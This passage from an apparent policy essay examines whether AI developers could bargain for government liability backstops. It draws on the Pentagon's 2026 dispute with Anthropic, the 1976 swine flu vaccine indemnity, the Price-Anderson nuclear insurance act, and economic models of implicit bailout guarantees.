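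A developer also has trouble taking back a model it has already delivered. Claude runs on systems belonging to the Pentagon or its contractors, and the District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access it there to alter it or shut it down. An agency in a dispute with its supplier could therefore keep using a working model for a while, if the contract allowed it, but it would not get the next one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also protect an agency from being cut off, but their usefulness depends on how close they are to the best closed models.

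The government has also tried to use the law to stop developers from suddenly withdrawing their models. A presidential memo in June 2026 barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on unless the government approves first, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The memo protects models already in service but doesn't require anyone to build new ones.

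### What developers need from Washington

Direct government contracts are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. But many of its private customers also sell to the government, and they can't easily use a supplier that the government has banned. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

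Developers also need permits and electricity for data centres, and export rules affect where they can install advanced chips and how fast Chinese competitors catch up. The White House has already used this dependence to get a promise from AI companies, announced in March 2026, not to pass the cost of data centres' power on to households. Developers want protection from lawsuits too, and a backstop would provide some of it.

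The government would find it awkward to use most of these powers against every developer. Delaying every developer's permits would slow the industry it is trying to promote, but delaying one company's would do the government little harm as long as the others kept building. The government's threats, like the developers', are more effective when the other side is divided.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

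Anthropic's terms for defence customers had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it could not check whether the Pentagon followed these limits. The limits caused no visible trouble until autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

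Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was over who decides how the military uses the technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, saying that a company may turn down the government's business, but a supplier that military missions depend on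 should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

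Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

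Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the second law. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, MeriTalk reported at the time.

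Lin's final ruling, on August 27, mostly favoured Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant to be used against hostile saboteurs. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also thought Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because he had treated Anthropic as a danger to national security in one and as essential to it in the other.

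The appeals court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and found no breach of the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

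On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

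The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's products without waiting for the outcome. In early March, it had given its offices 180 days to remove them. Around the end of that period, its technology chief said about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

### One refusal and several

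The Pentagon admired Anthropic's model and was already using it in classified systems during a war, but Anthropic could not keep two terms in its contract. It is hard to see how a single developer in that position could have forced the government to give it a cheap backstop. The result also doesn't depend on who wins in court. Even Judge Lin, who rejected the blacklisting, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which gave it a good alternative to accepting Anthropic's terms.

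Switching had costs, however, and these fell largely on contractors, so the Pentagon may have underestimated them. Trade groups told the California court that companies had lost contracts and that some would need to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The administration also became divided. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026; FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). The interest in Mythos suggests that a developer can regain some leverage, at least for as long as nobody else can match its model.

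The dispute is an imperfect guide to bargaining over a backstop because it was about control of military operations. Officials may tolerate more disruption over that than over an insurance premium. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue over what it described as deeply held values, whereas a company negotiating a price would probably have settled.

The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic acted alone. Hegseth could be relaxed about losing it because he had other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no comparable vendor to switch to. It could have invoked the Defense Production Act against all four, but it is easier to force reluctant companies to hand over existing models than to get their researchers to build better ones. The Pentagon's experience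 is consistent with the five-developer example, in which a single refusal causes a small loss, but it doesn't test whether a joint refusal would cause a large one.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and several technology trade associations filed another. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to sign with the Pentagon, which was looking for replacements for Anthropic. Developers have less to gain from making separate deals over a backstop, because covering one developer does not reduce the cover available to the next, and every developer would like cover to be cheap.

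Developers might not need to coordinate. If all insurers stopped covering the same kind of AI loss, or a court made developers liable for it, each company could decide separately to hold back its most dangerous models.

### Governments that host no frontier developer

According to Constantin, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. The Pentagon had months to change suppliers, and it had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not control. Customers who use a model over the internet have neither that time to switch nor copies of their own.

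A country in India's position also has fewer ways to push back. It can't threaten a developer's American permits or security clearances, and it has no law like the Defense Production Act that applies to a laboratory in San Francisco. It can restrict access to its own market, but that threat is much weaker from a small state than from the European Union.

Depending on AI developers doesn't necessarily mean that a foreign government should offer them generous cover. Anthropic could not have promised India uninterrupted access at any price, because the order that interrupted it came from the US government. A foreign government might do better to spend the money on a fallback, or to leave the largest losses to the United States, although its own citizens would then have no guarantee of compensation.

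Europe is somewhere in between. It has its own developers, and the French company Mistral has been building defence models. A European laboratory that refused military work would be in a different legal position from Anthropic, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. Constantin notes that the laboratory would have to rely on its contract, as it would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. A domestic model good enough for some of a European government's work would reduce the damage from losing an American one, and so the government might have to concede less to keep the American model.

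## Refusing to supply without cover: vaccine makers and reactor builders

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other developers were ready to replace it. In 1976, by contrast, the American government wanted flu vaccine from four companies and could not get it elsewhere in time. All four refused to deliver it without legal protection, and Congress granted that protection less than three months after the first refusal.

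### The swine flu vaccine

In February 1976, government scientists found that recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, had a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. More than 200 recruits had caught it and one person had died. President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and in April Congress approved $135 million to pay for it. Officials expected 200 million doses by the end of November.

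Vaccine makers were already nervous about lawsuits. In the 1974 case Reyes v. Wyeth, a federal appeals court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after taking Wyeth's vaccine. Wyeth had enclosed a printed warning, but the court said the company should have made sure the warning reached the family. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that the usual legal rules protected a company that made its vaccine properly and took reasonable steps to warn people. But it added that a sceptical lawyer could take Reyes to mean that makers would have to pay no matter what they did.

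According to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), an official at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) warned on January 5, a month before anyone identified the swine flu virus, that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business. He wanted the government to give them an indemnity, a promise to pay their legal liabilities, whenever it sponsored vaccinations. Colleagues at the health department blocked the idea. They doubted that makers would quit, and they worried about setting a precedent for every other public health programme.

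The department's lawyers spent the spring looking for a solution that did not need Congress. They offered to take over the duty to warn patients, but they could not offer a full indemnity because federal law barred agencies from making open-ended promises of money. Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Liability* suggests that three of the companies might have accepted that offer. The fourth, Merrell, broke off talks on May 24 and demanded an indemnity for everything except its own negligence. It was the smallest of the four but was due to make a quarter of the vaccine. Officials decided they could not manage without Merrell and sent Congress an indemnity bill in June.

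Merrell was in a stronger position than any single company in the five-developer example. The other vaccine makers had no obvious way to make up its share before winter, so even one refusal threatened the programme.

On June 25, the insurers' trade association told officials that the makers' existing cover would end on June 30 and that the makers would not get any more. Insurers feared the cost of defending lawsuits, including baseless ones, more than court awards. They had no experience to help them estimate how many of 200 million people might sue. All four makers then refused to carry the risk themselves. They kept producing vaccine but did not bottle it, and by late July they had 100 million doses in vats. Bottling and labelling would take weeks, so each week of argument delayed the first injections by at least a week.

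Some congressmen suspected the insurers were bluffing. Henry Waxman asked whether they were using the flu to "blackmail the American people". After televised hearings in July, the insurers proposed three plans for sharing the risk, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Legislation*. Only one was complete, and it was very expensive. When makers showed interest anyway, the plan's sponsors could not find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per company. The insurers probably weren't bluffing, since they couldn't put together enough cover even for customers who might have paid far more than usual.

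The bill looked likely to fail until August 1, when the press began reporting a deadly illness among men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days, swine flu was a possible cause. Laboratory tests then ruled it out (the men had what became known as Legionnaires' disease), but the Senate continued work on the bill and Ford lobbied the House. On August 10 the House passed it by three to one, before its members had received copies. Ford signed it two days later.

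The US Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* required people injured by the vaccine to claim from the federal government instead of the maker. They could claim on any legal ground that would have worked against the maker. The government could then recover the money from a maker that had been negligent or had broken its contract. The makers could earn no profit on the swine flu vaccine. Merrell got more or less what it had demanded in May, and the other three makers got the same terms.

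Taxpayers also paid for the makers' insurance against negligence. GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, found that the makers had bought $220 million of cover for $8.7 million and insured the first $10 million of losses themselves. The government funded both as production costs, but would get back any of the $10 million left over. Ahart (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*, had told Congress on GAO's behalf that the insurers might keep nearly all of their premium as profit. He also said that the first deliveries had slipped from July to October, mainly because of the liability dispute.

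The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to two insiders, Sencer and Millar (*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, 2006). It stopped in December. Swine flu had not spread, and about one recipient in 100,000 appeared to have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In the summer of 1978, the government agreed to compensate people who got Guillain-Barré from the vaccine without making them prove negligence. By the end of that year, people had filed about 3,300 claims seeking $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. By December 1983, the government had paid more than $73 million.

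That was less than $2 per person vaccinated but more than the $54 million the makers had received for the vaccine by September 1978. Two of them had claimed a combined profit of about $700,000, on an ordinary flu strain that some doses also contained. A company defending itself might have fought more of the claims and paid less than the government did. Even so, few companies would accept a risk of this size for so little profit, so officials had good reason to believe that the makers meant their refusal.

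### Permanent protection for vaccine makers

The 1976 law covered a single programme. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a permanent federal scheme to compensate people injured by routine vaccines. *Prevention and Control of Seasonal Influenza with Vaccines* explains that the law presumes a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in a table and appears within a set time. For any other injury, the applicant must prove the connection. The money comes from a tax on each dose, currently 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. According to *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths*, the scheme compensated just over 10,000 claims between 2006 and 2023, when Americans received more than 5 billion doses.

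The terms are flat, because a careful maker pays the same tax as a careless one. They are not obviously lenient, because compensation comes from the tax rather than the general budget. Flat terms do less harm here than they might in AI, because regulators must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it.

Supporters of legal protection feared that vaccine makers would otherwise leave the market. In the New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines*, the vaccine researcher Paul Offit blames lawsuits for leaving the United States with only two flu vaccine makers. But an official who had opposed indemnities before the swine flu programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that the number of vaccine makers had long been falling for unrelated reasons. If so, companies could blame lawsuits when they would have left anyway, and legal protection might have secured less supply than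 the government thought.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 went further than the 1976 law, which had left makers responsible for negligence. Once the health secretary declares an emergency, or a credible risk of one, nobody can sue the makers of the vaccines and drugs that the declaration covers. The only exception is wilful misconduct (Liu, 2010, *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*).

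Makers pay no premium or tax for this immunity. Injured people can apply to a separate fund, which depends on money from Congress. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* cites a GAO count of 51 payments, totalling almost $6.5 million. HRSA (2025), the agency that runs the fund, lists one payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Taxpayers bore most of the cost of injuries in 1976, but under the PREP Act the injured probably bear much of it themselves. A backstop for AI could also look cheap to the Treasury because it paid victims very little.

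The PREP Act already protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, so American officials had little to concede on liability when they signed supply contracts in 2020. Other governments had to negotiate. The European Union, ordering for 27 countries, agreed that its members would indemnify makers for some claims but left the companies legally liable. Brazil's health ministry complained publicly in January 2021 that Pfizer wanted the country to waive legal protection for Brazilian assets abroad. Brazil was short of vaccine in March, when it passed a law that let the government take on the liability, and it then signed a contract. India did not agree to indemnify Pfizer or Moderna and went without their vaccines.

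Governments kept many of the details secret, so these cases allow only a rough comparison. The United States was among the biggest buyers yet gave some of the broadest protection, so purchasing power alone doesn't explain the outcomes. India could hold out because its own companies were making vaccine in large quantities.

### What reactor builders would not do

A 1954 law let private companies own nuclear reactors for the first time. Green, who had worked on the law as a government lawyer, writes in *Nuclear Power* (1973) that everyone involved knew the cost of a serious accident might deter companies, but they tacitly agreed not to raise this while Congress was considering the bill, in case it alarmed the public. Industry executives met to discuss the problem within weeks of the law's enactment. Green calls this "gamesmanship".

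At first the companies disagreed about how urgently they needed help. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and licensed reactors, asked for their views. General Electric and the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison wanted government cover. Westinghouse, Consolidated Edison and others were willing to wait for the insurers, who were organising pools that would eventually offer about $60 million per site, four times as much as any other industry had obtained. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, the commission's staff then advised that the decision on federal cover should depend on whether the industry would go ahead without it, not on new technical evidence. This advice gave every company a reason to say it would not go ahead without cover.

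At a closed meeting in March 1956, Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building. The following year General Electric, one of the two main reactor suppliers, told Congress it would leave the business if no law passed. The House then approved the Price-Anderson Act by voice vote, and the Senate approved it without debate.

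Democrats had proposed an alternative, in which the government would build several demonstration reactors itself. The Senate approved the plan in 1956, but the Eisenhower administration opposed it and the House rejected it. The companies' refusal therefore worked partly because political leaders had ruled out going ahead without them.

The act provided $500 million of federal indemnity on top of the insurers' $60 million, and it capped the liability of everyone involved at the combined $560 million. A government study had estimated that, under extreme assumptions, an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The $560 million would have covered 8 percent of that damage and left nothing for deaths and injuries. The $500 million figure had no technical basis; a congressional aide had suggested it as the midpoint between zero and $1 billion. The commission had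 preferred unlimited indemnity, which would have compensated victims in full.

The price also had little basis. The commission's staff wanted to charge a nominal $100, because they saw no practical way to estimate the risk. The Bureau of the Budget objected that free cover would be a subsidy. The final law set a yearly fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat output, whatever the reactor's design or location. A reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat paid $30,000 a year for $500 million of cover. At that price, the government would break even if such a reactor caused a full payout about once in 17,000 years, but nobody in 1957 could know whether the fee was too low.

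Congress meant to stop issuing new indemnities in 1967, when it hoped insurers would have enough experience to take over. But in 1965 industry witnesses testified that they still could not proceed without protection, and Congress extended the deadline by ten years. The commission had ordered a new study of how much damage an accident could do but never published the results. Although an expiry date lets a government revise poor terms, an industry can use each renewal to threaten again not to proceed without protection.

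### What the public got in return

Defenders of these deals argue that the public benefited from the cover. Willis Gale, the chairman of Commonwealth Edison, told Congress that cheap atomic power would benefit everyone, so everyone should share the risk. An insurance company's president similarly told Neustadt and Fineberg that if swine flu really endangered the public, the government should take the risk.

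This argument works well for the 1976 vaccine. The government had decided how many doses to order and had urged everyone to take one, and the makers earned no profit on the swine flu vaccine. Injured people got a defendant that could pay. The vaccine turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in August. Sencer and Millar still think the government was right to put the public's protection first.

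They also think the makers' ultimatum made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. The dispute delayed vaccination by about three months, which could have led to many deaths if the virus had returned early. If officials had acted on the CDC proposal in January, they might have given the makers similar protection without the delay. Ahart urged Congress to settle liability before it needed another mass vaccination programme.

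The defence is weaker for reactors. By 1965 the country had more than a million kilowatts of nuclear capacity and no reactor accident had injured the public, but it is not clear how much of that capacity depended on the act. Several companies had been prepared to wait in 1955, and an expert panel told Congress in January 1956 that the lack of insurance would not hold up much private work for at least two or three years. If the reactors had been publicly owned, taxpayers would have borne the risk but also kept the benefits.

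Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers the nuclear scheme a success and recommends something similar for AI. Trout argues that a company can't pay more than it owns, so victims are better off if its liability is capped well above that amount and it is required to carry insurance. This makes sense for a small company, but the Price-Anderson cap also protected General Electric and Westinghouse, whose assets might otherwise have gone towards paying victims.

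### Why AI developers would find it harder to refuse

AI developers share some of the advantages that made these refusals believable, including having few competitors. But if one developer refused, a rival with enough computing power could serve its customers by running more copies of its own model, whereas a vaccine maker at full capacity can't quickly produce more doses. Replacing all the leading developers at once would be far harder, and open-weight models would fill only part of the gap.

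AI developers also lack a firm deadline to put pressure on the government. The vaccine makers had the flu season, which Congress could not postpone, and the government's position got worse every week that vaccine stayed in vats. The reactor builders had only the race with other countries to develop nuclear power. Competition with China is more like that race, because it makes officials impatient but gives them no date by which they must act. A war or a major cyberattack could create a real deadline, although agencies could keep using the models they already had.

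The greatest difference is how much the supplier would lose by refusing. Flu vaccine earned its makers almost nothing that year, and Westinghouse told Congress that it could not risk its finances for "a relatively small project". OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. If either withdrew its models to get cheaper cover, it would lose the revenue it needs to pay for computing power, and its customers would move to competitors. Google could hold out longer because it earns so much from advertising, but it would lose customers too.

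When insurers withdrew in 1976, vaccine makers could say that they had no choice. AI developers can point to the exclusions that insurers are now adding to their policies, but they have kept selling their models with very little insurance, so they can't easily claim to need public cover to operate. A court ruling could change this. Reyes gave vaccine makers and their insurers a new reason to worry two years before the swine flu programme. If a court made a developer pay for an enormous loss that a customer had caused with its model, developers could truthfully say that their risk had changed.

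### Refusals that would still be believable

A developer could more plausibly refuse classified work, which brings in little of its revenue and which it can't monitor. Private insurers would struggle to price the risk of a secret use. The government has protected contractors in this position before. The *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) traces nuclear contractors' indemnities back to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rival developers would still compete for the work, but each could ask for the same indemnity. If officials made the indemnity a standard clause, every developer would get the same terms without having to bargain together.

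A developer could also decline to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy. It might lose little revenue by holding them back, and once it released them, it could not recall the copies if something went wrong. A government that wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones might offer cover. But if the developer is refusing because the model is dangerous, its refusal protects the public, and free cover would encourage it to release the model anyway.

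Developers could also refuse high-risk uses, such as controlling a power grid or helping doctors choose treatments. They could ban these uses in their terms of service and keep their income from other uses. Hospitals and grid operators that wanted the models might then lobby for public cover on the developers' behalf. Refusal would give a developer the most bargaining power if only its model could do the job.

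All three refusals concern a narrow service, so the government could keep its cover narrow too. The 1976 law covered one vaccination programme, allowed no profit on the swine flu vaccine, and left the makers responsible for negligence. A general backstop is harder to justify as a way of securing supply, because developers already sell most of their products without one. The public would need something else in return, such as reliable compensation for victims or stricter safety conditions.

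## Free protection when no backstop has been agreed

A developer that operates without a backstop does not carry all of its own risk. Under the ordinary rule of limited liability, its shareholders can lose what they invested, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. Once a disaster has used up the company's assets, someone else bears the remaining losses. This gives every developer some free protection, so a developer may have good reason to turn down cover even at a fair price.

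### Why a fair price can look too high

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and victims could collect at most $50 billion from the developer, counting its cash, its computers and whatever a buyer would pay for the business. The expected loss is $500 million a year. The developer bears $50 million of that, because it can pay for only a tenth of the harm. The other $450 million a year falls on victims, or on taxpayers if the government compensates them.

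Bankruptcy would cost the owners more than the victims collect. Researchers would leave and customers would switch to competitors, so some future profits would disappear without anyone receiving them. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, describes technology companies as groups of talented people and failure as a useful way to disperse them. Shareholders would still lose money, even if the industry benefits. If bankruptcy would cost them another $100 billion, their expected cost rises by $100 million a year, to $150 million.

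How much the owners would pay for a backstop depends on its attachment point.

| Attachment point | Fair premium per year | Worth to the owners per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $450 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $490 million | $140 million |
| Zero | $500 million | $150 million |

If the government's cover begins at $50 billion, the developer loses all $50 billion of its assets before the government pays anything, so the cover helps only the victims. If it begins at $10 billion, the developer keeps $40 billion of assets and avoids bankruptcy. This protection is worth $140 million a year to the owners, but a fair premium would be $490 million. A developer therefore has less reason to join a voluntary scheme when the cover begins at a high level of losses.

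The owners would pay a fair price for full cover only if they had $500 billion to lose. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than that in March 2026. But a disaster on this scale might destroy much of a developer's value before any court reached a verdict, and insurance would not bring back lost customers.

The economist Steven Shavell named this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that the law gives people who can't pay for all the harm they might do too little financial reason to take care or to insure. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of disaster by spending $100 million a year on safety. This would prevent $250 million a year of expected harm but save the owners only $75 million, so they would lose money. Some companies would do it anyway, because their managers care about more than the shareholders' losses.

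### What the government's own expectations do to the price

The price falls further if both sides expect the government to compensate victims even without a deal. In that case, the government expects to pay $450 million a year if there is no deal. With full cover it would pay $500 million, only $50 million more, and the developer would gain $150 million. A deal therefore creates $100 million of value, all of it from avoiding bankruptcy. If the two sides split this equally, as in Nash's solution, the premium is $100 million, a fifth of the cover's expected cost. The government would be better off signing, even though the terms are very lenient.

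If the owners also thought there was a 60 percent chance that the government would save the company itself, the most they would pay for cover would fall from $150 million to $60 million a year.

A firm refusal to help would not solve the problem by itself. A government certain to pay nothing would have no financial reason to sell full cover for less than $500 million, and the owners would not pay more than $150 million. The two sides would not reach a voluntary deal, and victims would bear the $450 million, which is one argument for making cover compulsory.

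### A promise that is worth breaking

Before a disaster, a government wants developers and their lenders to believe that it won't rescue them, because they will then be more careful. After the disaster, a refusal can't undo the careless decisions, while a rescue might save jobs or keep a vital service running. Officials who meant their promise not to step in may then have good reasons to break it.

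Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a simple example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build flood defences there. But people know that if they build anyway, the government will want to protect them, so the announcement doesn't stop them.

A government could keep its promise not to rescue companies so that it is believed next time. But the officials in charge would be blamed for a collapse immediately, while their successors would get most of the benefit of a reputation for firmness. The temptation to break the promise also grows with the number of companies in trouble.

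Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer analysed that last effect for banks in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it, so the regulator has little reason to spend public money. When many fail at once, the survivors can't afford to buy them all, and outside buyers would run them less well. The regulator then finds it cheaper to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make similar loans, so that if they do fail, it is at the same time as other banks.

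Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of failing over the next decade, and the government will rescue them only if both fail. If their risks are unrelated, both fail with a probability of 1 percent, so the government rescues a failing developer one time in ten. If they use the same methods and always fail together, it rescues them every time. Each developer is still as likely to fail as before, but the chance that taxpayers must pay has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent.

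Banks also have a reason to differ from one another, because a bank that survives when its rival fails can buy that rival cheaply. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that the incentive to copy others was stronger for small banks than for large ones. Something similar might hold for a small AI developer, which the government would have little reason to save if it failed alone but might save if many developers failed together.

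Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole reached a related result in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). In their model, banks choose how heavily to rely on short-term borrowing, which is profitable but leaves them short of cash in a crisis. The government can help by cutting interest rates, but because this affects healthy and failing banks alike, it is worth doing only when many banks are in trouble. Short-term borrowing is therefore dangerous for a bank that does it alone but much safer when the others do it too. Each bank thus has reason to be as careful or as reckless as the rest.

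These models describe banks, and they do not show that AI developers are trying to fail together. Developers resemble each other for ordinary reasons, such as buying similar chips, reading the same research and hiring each other's staff. But the models suggest that an expected rescue could weaken a developer's incentive to pay for a safer method that its competitors don't use. They also show how free protection can benefit a whole industry without any agreement among its members.

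### How much implicit guarantees have been worth to banks

An implicit guarantee is a rescue that people expect even though no law or contract promises it. It does not appear in any budget. Economists estimate its value from the interest rates banks pay, because lenders who expect a rescue accept lower rates.

In *How Big Is the Implicit Subsidy for Banks Considered Too Important to Fail?* (2014), the International Monetary Fund used several methods to estimate how much banks gain from expected government support. One method compared credit ratings of a bank with and without likely government support, and converted the difference into an interest saving. Another used share prices to estimate what insurance against a bank's default should cost without a guarantee, then compared this with the actual price. For the most important banks in 2011 and 2012, the IMF put the yearly subsidy at $15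 billion to $70 billion in the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area.

In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), GAO compared the interest that large and small American banks paid on their bonds between 2006 and 2013. All 42 of its statistical models, which adjusted for differences in risk in various ways, showed that large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed that large banks paid more than small ones. But most of the models predicted that large banks would have paid less in 2013 if the risk of default had been as high as in 2008.

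The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The IMF compared banks with hypothetical versions of themselves without government support, while GAO compared large banks with small ones. Large banks can have higher costs for other reasons and still benefit from an expected rescue. GAO's results also suggest that the guarantee is worth little in calm years and a lot in a panic, so a low estimate in a calm year does not mean that the guarantee has gone.

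*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, compares what the largest American banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, at times when the banks were equally close to insolvency. Lenders charged much more after the collapse, which implies that they thought a rescue had become much less likely. The paper attributes the change to new rules for handling failing banks. This suggests that governments can make a refusal to rescue more credible, but the change took legislation and years of work by regulators, and it did not end improvised help. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, American regulators protected all of its depositors, including those with far more than the insured limit, but not its shareholders or bondholders.

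It is not clear how far any of this applies to AI. Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton found in *The End of Market Discipline?* (2016) that lenders paid little attention to the riskiness of the largest American financial companies, but found no such pattern among large companies in other industries. Investors might treat AI developers like those other companies. This would be hard to test, because much of the industry's borrowing takes place in private credit markets, where outsiders can't see the prices. Even a good estimate would measure only the protection for lenders, not how much harm a developer could cause the public without paying for it.

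### What OpenAI and the White House said in November 2025

On October 17, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a conference. Cowen pointed out that the federal government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position. According to the transcript, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman expected the government to become "the insurer of last resort" because AI's economic impact would be so large. He cited past financial crises. But he said he meant this differently from Cowen, and he did not expect the government to write policies as it does for nuclear power. He later said, "I don’t want them writing our insurance policies."

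Conversations with Tyler released the episode on November 5, the day OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event. She hoped that banks, private investors and perhaps governments would help pay for chips, and she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as transcribed in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). A guarantee would reduce the interest and let a company borrow more against the same equipment. For example, a lender that would normally finance 60 percent of a $10 billion chip purchase might finance 80 percent with a government guarantee. The buyer would then need $2 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered, "Exactly." She also said that no such plan was under way.

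Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" she was making about American industry, according to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume*.

The two remarks were soon confused. Altman had spoken 19 days before Friar, but Common Dreams presented his remark as if he had made it despite her retraction, and left out Cowen's question about nuclear insurance. Friar had described help with debts, while Altman had predicted that the government would end up bearing extreme losses. He did not ask it to, or say whether it would save companies or pay their victims. His answer matches the incentive in the worked example, since he expected protection and did not want government insurance. But people can dislike such insurance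 for other reasons, and an offhand reply on a stage is weak evidence of a strategy.

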